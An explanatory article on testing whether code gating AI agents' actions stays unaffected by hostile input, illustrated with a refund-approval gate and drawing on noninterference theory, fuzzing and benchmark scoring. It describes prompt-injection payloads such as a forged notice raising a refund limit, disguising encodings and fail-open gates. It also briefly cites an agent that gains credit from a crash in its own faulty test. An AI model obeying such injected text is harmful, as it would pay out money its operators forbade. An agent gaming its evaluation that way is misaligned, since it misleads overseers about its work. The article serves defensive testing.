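# Hostile-Input Trials: Testing Whether a Security Invariant Holds in Real Code

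## What is a hostile-input trial, and what is it meant to show?

A hostile-input trial is a test in which someone runs a working program on input that an attacker could have written, then checks whether the program makes the same security decision it would have made without that input. Testers run hundreds or thousands of these trials and report how many decisions changed. The programs tested make decisions, such as whether to release a payment or open a file, while handling text and records from unvetted people. Most recent examples involve AI agents, which are language models that call software tools in a loop to carry out a task for a user. The method predates AI agents and draws on software testing, the theory of information flow in secure systems, and reliability statistics.

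### A refund, an email and a gate

An online shop might have a support agent, built on a language model, that reads customers' emails and proposes refunds. The agent cannot issue refunds itself. It sends each proposal to a gate, the code that allows or refuses a proposed action. The gate's decision is its recorded output for one request: allow, refuse, or escalate to a member of staff. The gate uses the logged-in customer, the order, the proposed amount and a limit, say €100, but not the email. The agent should consider any good case the customer makes in the email when choosing what to propose, but nothing in the email should affect whether the shop's rules permit that refund.

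That requirement is a security invariant, a property that must hold on every run, whatever an attacker supplies. The email is untrusted input, meaning an attacker can choose its content, because anyone can open an account, buy a kettle and write to support.

The usual attack is prompt injection, in which someone writes instructions into content that a language model will read, so that the model follows them as though they came from its user or operator. *AgentSecBench*, a test suite for agents (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), explains that this works because the model receives trusted instructions and outside content as one sequence of text, with only prose to mark the boundary between them.

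The gate exists because nobody can yet rely on the model to resist hostile input. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe a growing line of work that treats the model as an untrusted component and enforces invariants in the system around it. They add that a probabilistic checker that denies unauthorized access 99% of the time still lets the attacker through 1% of the time. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing agents' authorization rules. As in the refund example, an agent proposes tool calls and a monitor checks each one before execution. The monitor is meant to block forbidden calls even when the agent deliberately proposes them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports a test without such a check, in which a real agent framework connected to a mock payment system executed an unauthorized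 payout. The identical call failed when a gate was in place.

A trial on the refund gate combines a base request with a payload. The base request is the trusted, structured part of the test case, which the tester holds fixed. Here it consists of customer 4417, order 20931, a proposed refund of €250 and a limit of €100. The payload is the hostile content that the tester places in the email, such as a notice that the finance department has raised the limit to €5,000. The gate refuses this refund when the email is ordinary. If it allows the refund when the email contains the payload, the tester has found a decision change, which is a difference between the decisions on the same base request with and without the payload.

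The trial holds the amount fixed, even though the agent chose it after reading the email, because the trial tests only the gate. In *CAGE* (2026), a proposal for certifying such gates, untrusted text can likewise influence what the agent proposes, but the gate reads only a validated record and the proposed action. So an email that persuades the agent to propose €90 when €40 was due does not violate the invariant, because the gate received a different request. If €90 is within the rules, the gate will allow it, and no trial of the email's effect on the gate will detect a problem.

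The email sometimes reaches the decision by design. *Kairos* (2026), a security monitor for agents, passes cases that fixed policy cannot settle to a "decision oracle", which compares the proposed effect with the user's task. That oracle reads untrusted content, and *Kairos* acknowledges that this makes it a target of prompt injection too. More often, the email reaches the decision by accident. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes a gate that opens only after certain authorization variables have been set, and warns that an injection can forge the authorization if the body of a retrieved email may set one of them, such as a flag for a confirmed recipient. In the refund shop, the equivalent would be a summarizing step that fills in a "manager approved" field from the email thread. Programming errors can also let the email affect the decision. If code pastes the email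 into a structured record without escaping its quotation marks, the sender can add a second "limit" field. If an error handler answers "allow" when the gate runs out of time, a sender can get approval by writing an email long enough to cause a timeout. A later section covers gates that never receive the untrusted text, for which the argument is different.

### The invariant as an equation

Write *D* for the gate's decision, *s* for the trusted part of a request and *u* for the untrusted part. The invariant is then

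D(s, u) = D(s, u′)  for every trusted part s and all untrusted parts u and u′.

The equation compares every possible email with every other, but a tester can instead compare each email with one ordinary baseline email, u₀. If D(s, u) = D(s, u₀) for every u, then any two emails produce the same decision as u₀ and therefore as each other. Each base request needs only one baseline run, plus one run per trial.

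The notation assumes that *D* is a function, so the same request with the same email always yields the same decision. This is true of a gate made of ordinary comparisons, but a gate that calls a language model may return different decisions for the same email. For such systems, Alpay and Alpay replace equality with a bound on probabilities. The chance of a prohibited outcome under an attacker's text may differ from its chance under a benign text by at most a small number ε, provided the two texts agree in whatever the policy lets the system use. They estimate the difference from paired runs by subtracting the violation rate on benign controls from the rate on attacks.

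### Noninterference, read for integrity

Security researchers have had a name for guarantees of this shape for over forty years. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called it noninterference. A group of users G, working with a set of commands A, does not interfere with a user v if nothing that G does with those commands affects what v sees. Their formal criterion is a deletion. Take any sequence of commands w, strike out every command in A that a member of G issued, and call the remainder P(w). The property holds if

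out(w, v) = out(P(w), v)

for every sequence w, where out(w, v) is the output that v receives after the machine has processed w.

Most later work applied this to confidentiality, with holders of secrets as G and the public as v. For integrity, G is the untrusted party and v is someone who relies on a result. This use fits the original definition, since Goguen and Meseguer's first example is about integrity. In that example, A is the set of commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F. If A does not interfere with v, then no use of those commands can change what v reads from F. In the refund shop, the attacker's command is to send an email with a chosen text, and v is the payment system, which reads the gate's decision.

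The equation for *D* replaces one email with another, whereas Goguen and Meseguer delete commands. Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues also use replacement in *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014). They label every value in a small abstract machine as secret or public and call two starting states indistinguishable if they differ only in secret values. The machine is noninterfering if any two runs that start in indistinguishable states and both halt also end in indistinguishable states. This definition fits the gate if "secret" is replaced with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted".

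Noninterference should be required only of the gate, whose decision on a given proposal must be the same whatever the email says. It should not be required of the whole support system, because the agent is supposed to read the email and act on it. An email about a broken kettle, for example, should lead to a different proposal from an email of thanks.

### Why one run proves nothing

Suppose an auditor opens the gate's log and finds a single entry, which shows that the gate allowed a €60 refund on order 20931 when the email was full of injected instructions. The auditor cannot tell from this entry whether the invariant held. The gate may have allowed the refund because €60 is under the limit, in which case it would have done so for any email, or the instructions may have worked. To distinguish the two cases, the auditor needs a second run of the same request with a harmless email.

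Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, generalized this observation. They model one execution of a system as a trace, a sequence of states. Many security rules are properties of single traces; a system obeys such a rule if each of its traces is acceptable on its own. Noninterference is different, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on what the system does in another. Clarkson and Schneider therefore treat policies like noninterference as properties of the system's whole set of traces, and call them hyperproperties.

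Within this class they single out k-safety properties, whose violations always show up in at most k finite traces. For a deterministic gate, the refund invariant is a k-safety property with k = 2. Any violation can be shown with two runs that have the same trusted part but different decisions, but not with a single run.

They also prove that a k-safety property of a system reduces to an ordinary single-run property of k copies running side by side. A test program for the refund gate uses a simple form of this reduction when it runs the gate on (s, u₀) and (s, u) and asserts that the two decisions match. A monitor that watches live traffic one request at a time has no such pair to compare, so it would have to replay each request with the email swapped out to detect a changed decision.

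### Relative and absolute tests

Comparing paired runs is a relative test, which checks whether the decision changed. An absolute test checks whether the decision was acceptable. For the refund gate, it might be "no forbidden refund is ever allowed", and a single run is enough to fail it. Clarkson and Schneider give access control, the rule that every operation must fall within its requester's rights, as an example of a single-trace property, and the refund rule has the same form.

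People easily take a pass on one test for a pass on the other. Four simple gates show how far apart they are.

| Gate | Relative test: the email never changes the decision | Absolute test: no forbidden refund is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses every refund | Passes | Passes |
| Allows every refund | Passes | Fails |
| Applies the rules, but refuses whenever the email contains the word "chargeback" | Fails | Passes |
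| Applies the rules and ignores the email | Passes | Passes |

The gate that allows everything would never change a decision because of a hostile email, but it would pay out whatever the agent proposed. The "chargeback" gate never loses the shop money but still breaks the invariant, because anyone who can get that word into a customer's email thread can block a refund the customer is owed. The gate that refuses everything passes both tests but is useless, so a tester also has to confirm that legitimate refunds go through. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* reports no bypasses across 48 attack inputs in its own test suite, and it separately requires that the gate allow authorized benign calls.

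The same suite contains a case that the relative test would miss. One input sets the payment amount to NaN ("not a number"), a value computers use for undefined arithmetic. In most programming languages, any greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a gate that refuses when the amount is greater than the limit will let NaN through, whatever the email says. A relative trial holds the amount fixed, so even if the base request had NaN as its amount, the gate would allow the refund with or without the payload, and the two decisions would match.

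The relative test takes less work than an absolute test because it needs only the baseline, not a person or second program to determine the right decision for each case. The two can also be combined. If a person has checked that the gate decides a base request correctly with an ordinary email, and the invariant holds for that request, then the gate decides it correctly with every email. The tester therefore judges only a handful of decisions by hand and checks that the rest match the baseline.

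### Where the method comes from

The practice of feeding programs large amounts of bad input goes back to *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989). One of the three researchers had logged in from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. The rain added stray characters to his commands, and he was surprised that these crashed standard programs. The experiment was listed as a student project for a graduate operating systems class at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in the fall of 1988. The researchers then wrote a generator of random characters, called *fuzz*, and fed its output to 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX. On almost every version, between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung.

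The technique, which became known as fuzzing, made it easy to test programs automatically, including with input that no sensible user would type. It also made failures repeatable, since the tool could save its character stream and restart from the same random seed. Miller and colleagues counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung, and did not check whether its output was correct, so a refund gate that allowed a forbidden payment without crashing or hanging would have passed.

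A program's output is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer, a difficulty software engineers call the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addresses part of this problem by deriving a new test from one the program seems to have passed and checking a relation that must hold between the two. One of the paper's examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Checking its answer directly is impractical, but in a network without one-way links the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester swaps the endpoints and compares the distances. Another example shows that a faulty program can pass a test. A search routine looks for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly reports position 6, but it fails to find the neighbouring entries 18 and 40 because an error makes it skip part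 of the list. The refund trial is a metamorphic test that replaces the email and checks that the decision stays the same.

The last requirement was a way to write the relation down once and have a machine search for exceptions. *QuickCheck*, a tool for the programming language Haskell that Claessen and Hughes presented in 2000, let programmers state properties as ordinary functions and then tested each property on many random cases. Programmers could also write their own generators for these cases. This matters a great deal for a gate, because random characters rarely form a valid refund request, and even more rarely one that includes a persuasive false claim about the finance department.

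Hriţcu and colleagues used QuickCheck to search for violations of noninterference. Their tool generated pairs of small programs that differed only in secret values, ran both, and compared the public results. The first counterexample had four instructions and stored the public number 1 at a memory address given by a secret, which was 0 in one run and 1 in the other. The position of the 1 revealed the secret, even though the secret itself never entered public memory. A gate would have the same flaw if the email influenced which customer's record it loaded, even if no word of the email ended up in the record. With their best strategies for generating programs and stating the property, the tool found simple counterexamples for more than 45 bugs.

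### The 10,000-trial suite

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show that a program has faults but cannot show that it has none. In *Trace-Guided Synthesis of Effectful Test Generators*, Zhou, Desai and colleagues (2026) describe property-based testing similarly, saying that the bugs it reports are real but that it may miss others. This limit applies to the refund gate because its invariant contains the words "for all". One pair of unequal decisions refutes the invariant, but a pair of equal decisions confirms it only for the one request and email tested.

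The following suite serves as the worked example from here on. A tester writes 50 payloads, each a different attempt to influence the refund decision. The tester then puts every payload into 20 encodings, which are different ways of writing the same content: plain text, text hidden in the formatting code of the email, text with letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets, and so on. Ten base requests supply the trusted part, some of them refunds that the rules permit and some that they forbid, so that a decision could move in either direction. Every encoded payload meets every base request:

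50 payloads × 20 encodings × 10 base requests = 10,000 trials.

The tester does ten more runs with an ordinary email to get the baselines. The tester then compares the decision in each of the 10,000 trials with the baseline for its base request and finds no difference.

Read literally, this is a list of 10,000 equations of the form D(s, u) = D(s, u₀). It contains only 1,000 distinct hostile emails, each used ten times, and those emails are rewritings of 50 ideas. The invariant covers every email that anyone could send. Even if we count only emails of exactly 1,000 characters, typed with the 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard, there are 95 to the power of 1,000 of them, which is a 1,978-digit number. Real reports of this kind can be narrower still. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark of security invariants in agent software, reports zero decision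 changes but claims only that the recorded refusals did not stem from a few named differences in formatting, city, letter case and spacing. Whether 10,000 matching decisions also support a numerical bound on the rate of changes depends on how the tester chose the inputs.

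## How are thousands of hostile inputs constructed?

The tester in the worked example produced 10,000 trials by combining every payload on a list with every encoding and every base request. Testers can also list every possible input, corrupt real examples, or write a program that generates inputs. The method determines which faults the trials can expose, and measurements on deliberately broken systems show that it can matter far more than the number of trials.

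### Running every combination

If only a few inputs are possible, a tester can run all of them. Suppose a refund request has ten structured fields, such as currency, payment method and order status, and the tester chooses four values for each. That makes 1,048,576 combinations. At a thousandth of a second per run, a computer finishes in under 18 minutes. If the gate calls a language model and each run takes a second, the job takes 12 days, and adding an eleventh field would increase that to about seven weeks.

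A full run covers the chosen values completely, but it gives no evidence about a fifth value the tester didn't include, such as the NaN amount described earlier. Free text is much harder to enumerate. A tester could run all 866,496 emails of up to three keyboard characters, which would include a stray quotation mark, but these emails are too short to contain an injected sentence.

Hriţcu and colleagues met the same limit when testing noninterference on a small abstract machine. Some of the faults they planted in it show up only in programs of 10 to 15 instructions. The fuller version of the machine has ten kinds of instruction, so there are 10¹⁵ sequences of 15 instructions, even ignoring the numbers they contain. They also tried KLEE, a tool that explores a program's possible paths and solves for inputs that follow each one. Without expert tuning, it exposed only the simplest of the planted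 faults.

### Covering every pair of values

A covering array is a set of tests, much smaller than the set of all possible combinations, in which every combination of values for any two fields appears at least once. Using one assumes that most faults depend on the values of only one or two fields.

With ten fields there are 45 pairs of fields, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 combinations to cover. A single test covers 45 of them, because it sets all ten fields at once. No set of fewer than 16 tests can work, since any two fields need 16 tests to show their 16 combinations. The following construction takes 28:

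1. Start with five fields. A standard table from the design of experiments, called an orthogonal array, sets them in 16 tests so that any two of the five show all 16 combinations.
2. Give the other five fields the same values, so that field 6 copies field 1, field 7 copies field 2, and so on. The 16 tests now cover every pair of fields except the five pairs in which one copies the other, where the two values have always been equal.
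3. Add 12 tests, one for each ordered choice of two different values. In each, set the first five fields to one value and the last five to the other.

So 28 tests replace more than a million, but they can miss a fault that needs three particular values at once, such as a gate that ignores the limit only for partial refunds in yen to a gift card. There are 7,680 combinations of three values, and 28 tests can contain at most 3,360 of them, so more than half never run. Covering them all would take at least 64 tests.

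Covering arrays suit the trusted part of a refund trial. The worked example has ten base requests, and 28 well-chosen requests would test every pair of values. Covering arrays are less useful for the email, because a tester would first have to describe emails by fields, such as language, length and the position of the payload, and the array would vary only those fields.

### Mutation and grammars

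A mutation fuzzer starts with valid inputs and damages them slightly, for example by changing a character, deleting a line or pasting in part of another input. Many of these tools also record which parts of the program each input reaches, and keep the inputs that reach new parts so they can be changed further. Mutation takes little effort and produces malformed inputs that people are unlikely to think of. It rarely produces an input that needs several coordinated changes, such as a longer attachment and a length field corrected to match.

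A grammar-based fuzzer builds inputs from the rules of a format, so they get past the first parser and exercise the code behind it. But the fuzzer generates only inputs that its grammar permits. If the refund gate mishandles a record with an unescaped quotation mark, a fuzzer that always escapes quotation marks will not expose the bug.

Even well-formed inputs can fail later checks. Hriţcu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Klein and others on the Racket programming language's virtual machine, whose verifier rejected 88% of the randomly generated programs. A simple repair step, which among other things replaced out-of-range positions with valid ones, reduced the rejection rate to 42%. The tests then exposed more than two dozen faults in a model of the machine but missed three known ones.

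### Generating pairs for a two-run property

Zhou and colleagues say that writing a good random-case generator for a tool like QuickCheck is a known obstacle to property-based testing. They note that generators for properties with deep structural requirements still merit their own research papers.

Hostile inputs are harder to construct when a fault depends on a sequence of events. For example, a test for double refunds must complete one refund before requesting a second. Zhou and colleagues built Clouseau, a tool that derives generators from short descriptions of such dependencies. For a data store, the description might state that reading a key returns a value only if an earlier step wrote one under that key. In their own evaluation, the resulting generators were significantly more effective than the default strategies and competitive with handwritten generators. If the descriptions don't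 constrain the order of operations, though, Clouseau's generators amount to random testing.

Each test of noninterference also needs two runs whose trusted parts match. If a generator drew two complete refund requests independently from the ten-field space above, their trusted parts would match once in 1,048,576 attempts on average, and the tester would have to discard the rest. Hriţcu and colleagues avoid this by generating one starting state at random, then copying it and changing only the secret parts, so the trusted parts always match. This method can still produce any matching pair. For the refund gate, the tester generates one request and changes only the email to make the second.

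In the abstract machine, the tester can compare results only if both programs halt normally, so a pair has to be discarded if the changed value crashes either program. The equivalent in the refund shop is an email that the mail server rejects before the request reaches the gate. Discarding too many cases slows the testing and also distorts it, because some kinds of input survive more often than others. Hriţcu and colleagues therefore favoured valid memory addresses both when they generated the first program and when they varied the second.

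The pairing also matters after a test fails. QuickCheck cuts a failing input down to a smaller one that still fails, so a person can see the cause. Cutting the two programs separately would usually leave them mismatched, so Hriţcu and colleagues removed or simplified the same element in both. For one of the planted faults, this reduced programs of 20 to 40 instructions to just four instructions.

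### Six planted faults and five generators

The abstract machine has a program, a memory and a stack of numbers that instructions add to and take from. Its basic version has seven instructions: push a number onto the stack, remove one, load from memory, store to memory, add, do nothing, and halt. Each instruction has a rule for labelling its result as public or secret, and a wrong rule can break noninterference.

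Hriţcu and colleagues planted six faults in these rules, one at a time, and measured how long each of five generators took to expose each one. Each measurement ran for five minutes or until it produced 4,000 counterexamples.

- **Uniform:** choose 20 to 50 instructions at random, all equally likely. The programs ran for an average of 0.47 steps. About three-quarters of them stopped because an instruction needed a number from an empty stack.
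- **Weighted:** choose "push" and "halt" more often. The average rose to 2.69 steps.
- **Sequences:** also insert instructions that belong together, such as pushing a value, pushing an address and then storing. The average rose to 3.86 steps.
- **Sequences with valid addresses:** also prefer numbers that are real memory positions, for an average of 4.22 steps.
- **By execution:** run the program while building it, and add only instructions that do not crash it in its current state. These programs ran for more than 11 steps.

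The table gives the mean time to expose each fault, in milliseconds. A dash means the generator did not find the fault within five minutes.

| Planted fault | Uniform | Weighted | Sequences | With valid addresses | By execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every pushed number public | 3,553 | 309 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Labels every stored number public | 7,660 | 426 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
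| Labels every sum public | 83,247 | 5,344 | 562 | 30 | 0.87 |
| Lets a store through a secret address overwrite a public number | 47,366 | 1,714 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Ignores a secret address when labelling a loaded number | – | – | 73,116 | 2,259 | 4.03 |
| Ignores a secret address when labelling a stored number | – | – | 38,036 | 32,227 | 1,234 |
| *Tests per second* | 24,129 | 11,466 | 8,541 | 7,915 | 3,284 |
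| *Discarded cases* | 79% | 62% | 65% | 59% | 4% |

The generator that ran the fewest tests per second was the best at finding nearly every fault. Multiplying the time each generator took by its speed gives a rough count of the tests it ran. The uniform generator needed about two million tests to expose the faulty sum rule, while the generator that builds by execution needed about three tests. The uniform generator ran about seven million tests in five minutes without exposing the faulty load rule, which the generator that builds by execution exposed in about 13 tests.

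These figures also show that the usefulness of 10,000 tests depends on how they are built. The uniform generator needed about 86,000 tests on average to find the fault it found most easily, so 10,000 uniform tests would probably have reported no violations against any one of the six broken machines. The same number of tests built by execution would probably have exposed the fault in each of them, since the hardest took about 4,000. Planting faults made this difference visible, and a later section discusses the technique as a way to check a test suite.

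### Comparing more than the final result

Hriţcu and colleagues then added jumps, calls and returns to the machine and raised the number of planted faults to 14. Their best generator exposed 13. The fault it missed let a program remove a return address from the stack, and demonstrating it takes at least 11 instructions. They changed what the test compared instead of improving the generator again.

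Comparing the stack and the program position at the end of each run, as well as the memory, exposed the missing fault after 52 seconds on average. Starting the runs with arbitrary contents in the stack and memory brought this down to 16 seconds. Comparing the two runs throughout, wherever their states should match, brought it down to 1.8 seconds. Finally, replacing whole runs with single steps from very small, arbitrary states exposed each of the 14 faults in under 20 milliseconds on average, and the one that had been missing in less than half a millisecond.

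The refund gate allows a similar change. A tester who compares only "allow" or "refuse" will miss an email that makes the gate load the wrong customer's record if the refund is within both customers' limits. A tester who also compares the loaded record and the limit would find the fault on the first such trial.

Stricter comparisons can produce false alarms, because a run that starts from an arbitrary state may start from one the machine could never reach. Hriţcu and colleagues saw no false alarms on this machine, but they had to work out which differences between states were harmless and prove that the stricter properties implied the original one. Another group that included some of them later proved the machine's single-step property with a proof assistant and found no fault that the tests had missed. On a more complex machine, comparing only final results was practical only for finding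 trivial faults. Comparing the runs as they went along exposed many accidental mistakes in the team's first implementation.

### Altering real programs: 4,278 variants

Most of those faults were planted, and the machine was built for study. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (Si and Zhang, 2026) tested a working checker with material from real use. The system simplifies projects written in Scratch, a language in which children and hobbyists build games by snapping blocks together. An untrusted optimizer proposes a change, such as deleting a costume that no character wears, and the checker should accept it only if the player would notice no difference. A wrong acceptance is like a gate allowing a forbidden refund, so this is an absolute test.

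Si and Zhang built the hostile inputs from changes that the optimizer had proposed for 300 projects from the public Scratch site and 400 from an existing dataset. They added a second, undeclared edit to each proposal by altering a constant or a field, inserting a statement, or deleting an unrelated block. The checker had to reject every variant because each contained more than the declared change, and it rejected all 4,278.

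One of the six kinds of simplification removes an assignment to a variable if a later assignment overwrites it before anything can read it. Of the 300 public projects, 105 assign a variable twice, but none contained an assignment that could be removed safely, so Si and Zhang had to insert one to test this part of the checker.

An earlier audit had found eight false accepts in parts of the checker that had passed their own test suites. In one case, the optimizer deleted an unused costume, which left every picture unchanged but renumbered the remaining costumes. A second character displayed the costume number on the screen, so the player would have seen a difference. In all eight cases, the checker had overlooked a way for a change to reach the player. Si and Zhang fixed them before the campaign that found no false accepts.

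The 4,278 variants would probably not have exposed these errors. Each variant contained an extra edit, and Si and Zhang state that the campaign tests the part of the checker that detects extra edits. In the costume case, there was no extra edit, and the problem was the declared edit itself. To test for mistakes more like this, they wrote a careless optimizer that ignores when the screen redraws. It made 256 removals across the two collections. Running the projects before and after showed that 51 removals changed what the player would see, and the checker rejected all 51. Those 51 inputs are better evidence about such mistakes than the 4,278 variants, although the checker's own developers produced the campaign, the audit and the careless optimizer.

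### Fifteen properties for Tracekit Box

A fuzzing campaign can also start from a list of security properties. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that runs each AI agent's job in a small virtual machine with no network card. The agent's commands, connections and file changes must pass through code on the host computer, where a separate program decides whether to allow them and signs a record. Everything the agent sends is untrusted input to that code.

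Ghosh wrote 15 fuzz targets, mostly for the code that handles this input. A fuzz target is a function that receives generated input, runs part of the program on it and checks the result. Each of the 15 checks a stated property. For example:

- The approved command line must parse back into exactly the command that runs.
- The network proxy must refuse a blocked address however someone writes it.
- If the system accepts a set of file changes, the version-control program *git* must not find a file in it that the system overlooked.
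- When the proxy removes a secret from a response, none of it may remain, wherever the data happens to split into pieces.

Several of these compare two readings of the same data, as a refund trial compares two decisions. Differences between readings are a common source of security faults, because one program approves the data based on its reading and another acts on a different reading.

The targets produced nine findings, and Ghosh reports having fixed them all. Six were in the network proxy. One could have sent a real credential to the wrong site, because two programs might interpret a request's destination differently. In three, the proxy did not fully remove a secret from a response, and two were gaps in the set of blocked addresses. The three findings outside the proxy were a set of file changes that the system and *git* interpreted differently, a command whose approved text would not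 have named the program that ran, and an error message that could reveal part of a secret.

Ghosh does not describe any of the nine findings as a crash, so a fuzzer that watched only for crashes and hangs, as Miller and colleagues did in 1989, would have missed them all. Checking properties made the findings possible. More running time also helped, since one of the nine appeared only when an existing target was run again after the original campaign. Random input still does not test the code against a deliberate opponent, and Ghosh notes that no study has yet put a capable agent in the sandbox with instructions to escape.

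### Written payloads and encodings

These generators are unlikely to produce a convincing notice from the finance department, so testers rely on people or language models to write one. Such payloads matter most where a model reads the email before the decision is made, as in the summarizing step that fills in a "manager approved" field. If the gate consists of ordinary comparisons, how convincing the email is does not affect the result, and an odd quotation mark or an extreme length is a more useful test.

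Written payloads cover only the failures their writers thought of. The Scratch checker's test suites included cases with costumes removed, but none with a second character that displayed the costume's number. Language models make it easy to produce a thousand versions of the finance notice. Many may make the same claim in different words, so someone has to group them to find out how many different ideas the suite contains.

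Encodings multiply the number of inputs, because each one can be applied automatically to every payload. They test whether any step decodes the disguised text after a filter has passed it and before the decision. If no step decodes a given encoding, every payload in that encoding reaches the gate as meaningless characters. In the worked example, one encoding accounts for 50 × 10 = 500 trials, all of which would then show only that the gate ignores meaningless text.

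### What the number of trials counts

The total in the worked example is a product, so one more payload adds 200 trials, one more encoding adds 500, and one more base request adds 1,000. A new payload, which takes a new idea for an attack, is the hardest of these to produce but raises the total least. A tester could report 20,000 trials by doubling the base requests and leaving the emails unchanged.

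The same total can also describe very different suites.

| Payloads | Encodings | Base requests | Distinct emails | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

The last suite is built on a single idea. It might still be the right choice for a gate with complicated rules and one known weak point, since it covers 100 different refunds. But if that idea cannot affect the gate, all 10,000 trials will probably have the same result, and this dependence between trials limits the statistical conclusions they can support.

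Repeating trials can inflate the total further. If the gate is deterministic and the tester runs each of the 10,000 trials ten times under the same conditions, the tester can report 100,000 trials without adding any new inputs.

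## How is a trial run and scored in real code?

To test whether a hostile email can win the €250 refund that the gate normally refuses, the tester's program takes these steps:

1. Restore the test copy of the shop to a saved state in which order 20931 has no refund.
2. Submit the request with an ordinary email, and record the gate's decision and any payment.
3. Restore the saved state again.
4. Submit the same request with the payload in the email, by the route a real customer's email takes.
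5. Record the decision and any payment.
6. Compare the two records and classify the run as held, violated or inconclusive.

If the gate is deterministic, steps 1 and 2 need to be run only once per base request. A mistake at almost any step can hide a real decision change or produce a false one.

### Restoring a clean state

Suppose the shop allows one refund per order. If one trial pays a refund on order 20931 and the tester doesn't undo it, the gate will refuse every later request on that order. Later trials of a permitted refund will then show decision changes that the emails did not cause. Later trials of a forbidden refund will show no change, even with a payload that would have worked on a clean system.

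Ordinary software tests can also affect each other's results through shared state. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) uses "polluter" for a test that alters shared state, and "victim" for a test that passes alone but fails after a polluter.

Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, reproduced the effect with pairs of agent runs that used the same service. The first run requested a change to a stored value, and the second run's score depended on that value. The first run altered the second's score in 150 of 200 pairs, including every pair in which the service delayed the change and no others. The number fell to 0 of 200 when the reset waited for the change to finish, restored the value and checked it. The delays were built into the experiment, so it shows how the fault arises but not how common it is. In the refund shop,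 if a tester restores the database while a refund is still in a queue, the refund may reappear in the database a moment later.

Restoring a whole machine is more thorough. *HAVE* (Sammartino and Pasquini, 2026) describes a tool that measures how often known attacks succeed on a particular computer. The tool restores a snapshot of the virtual machine before every attempt, so each one starts from the same conditions.

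### Using the shipped entry point

Calling the gate's decision function directly with a hand-built request record is the quickest way to run 10,000 trials, but it skips the steps through which an email could change the decision in earlier examples: building the record, summarizing the email thread and handling a timeout. The trials would show no decision changes, even though an email could still change the decision through any of these steps in the live shop.

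Mocks can hide the same faults. A mock is a simulated substitute for a component that the program depends on. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), a study of mocks written by language models, lists payment gateways among such components. If the tester replaces the summarizing model with a mock that always returns the same summary, no email can change that summary. If the tester replaces the payment service, the trial cannot reveal that the gate reads "1.000" as one euro and the real service reads it as a thousand. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tests for this kind of mismatch in coding agents by passing each command through the vendor's unmodified checker and a real command shell, then comparing what the checker permitted with the observed effects.

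*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) gives a harmless example from a grading application built with an AI assistant. The deployment software removed the dollar signs from a stored password hash on the way to the server, so the proxy rejected the correct password. The paper argues that machine-written tests accumulate where they are easy to write and stay sparse where components meet.

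The tester still needs one substitute, a fake bank, to avoid paying 10,000 real refunds. It should receive each transfer after the shop's own payment service has read the request, and it should record every one. The tester should also confirm that each payload arrived, because if a spam filter deletes the email, the trial tests only the filter and not the code behind it.

### Recording the decision and the effect

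A gate can record "refuse" while the money leaves the account anyway, for instance because a second code path sends the payment without waiting for the gate's decision. The tester therefore needs to check both what the gate decided and whether the money moved.

The choice of evidence can reverse a score. Agent Security Bench, a widely used set of attacks on agents, counts an attack as successful when the agent calls the harmful tool, even if the agent also writes that it refuses. According to *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), 5–28% of the benchmark's successful attacks include such a refusal. A scorer that read only the agent's reply would have counted them as failures.

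A trial's result can also depend on when it is scored. Casheekar and Tangirala recorded a failure in all 150 trials with a delayed change when they scored as soon as the agent stopped, and a success in all 150 when they waited for the service to finish. Their rule is to assign a final label only once nothing pending could change it, and otherwise to report the outcome as unresolved. For a refund, that means waiting until the payment has gone through, failed, or been cancelled with no chance of going through later.

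### Held, violated or inconclusive

With an ordinary email, the gate refuses the €250 refund and the shop pays nothing. The hostile run can then end in several ways.

| With the hostile email | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The gate refuses and the shop pays nothing | Held | Both runs match |
| The gate allows the refund and the shop pays €250 | Violated | The decision changed |
| The gate allows the refund, but the payment service is down | Violated | The decision changed, even though no money moved |
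| The gate records a refusal, but the shop pays €250 | Violated | The recorded refusal had no force |
| The gate crashes and the shop pays €250 | Violated | The crash acted as an approval |
| The gate crashes and the shop pays nothing | Inconclusive | The gate reached no decision |
| The mail server rejects the email | Inconclusive | The gate never received the request |

Some designers let a crash count as an approval. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a "fail-open" gate. If the gate's own code raises an error, the system logs the error and lets the agent's call proceed, to avoid blocking legitimate work. A tester who marked every crash as inconclusive would set aside the runs in which an attacker got past such a gate by crashing it.

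If the same email causes a crash with no payment every time, the tester should also try that email on a refund that the rules permit. If the shop treats a missing answer as a refusal, the sender can block a refund that the customer is owed, and the run violates the invariant. The tester must also find out which program crashed. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a faulty test program, sees it crash, and gets credit for finding a defect in the target.

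Testers should keep the raw records, because scoring rules have bugs too. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test suite for office agents, rescored all 20,022 earlier runs after correcting its scoring rules. It also voids a run, excluding it from every result, if the agent asked the user to verify something and the test had no reply ready.

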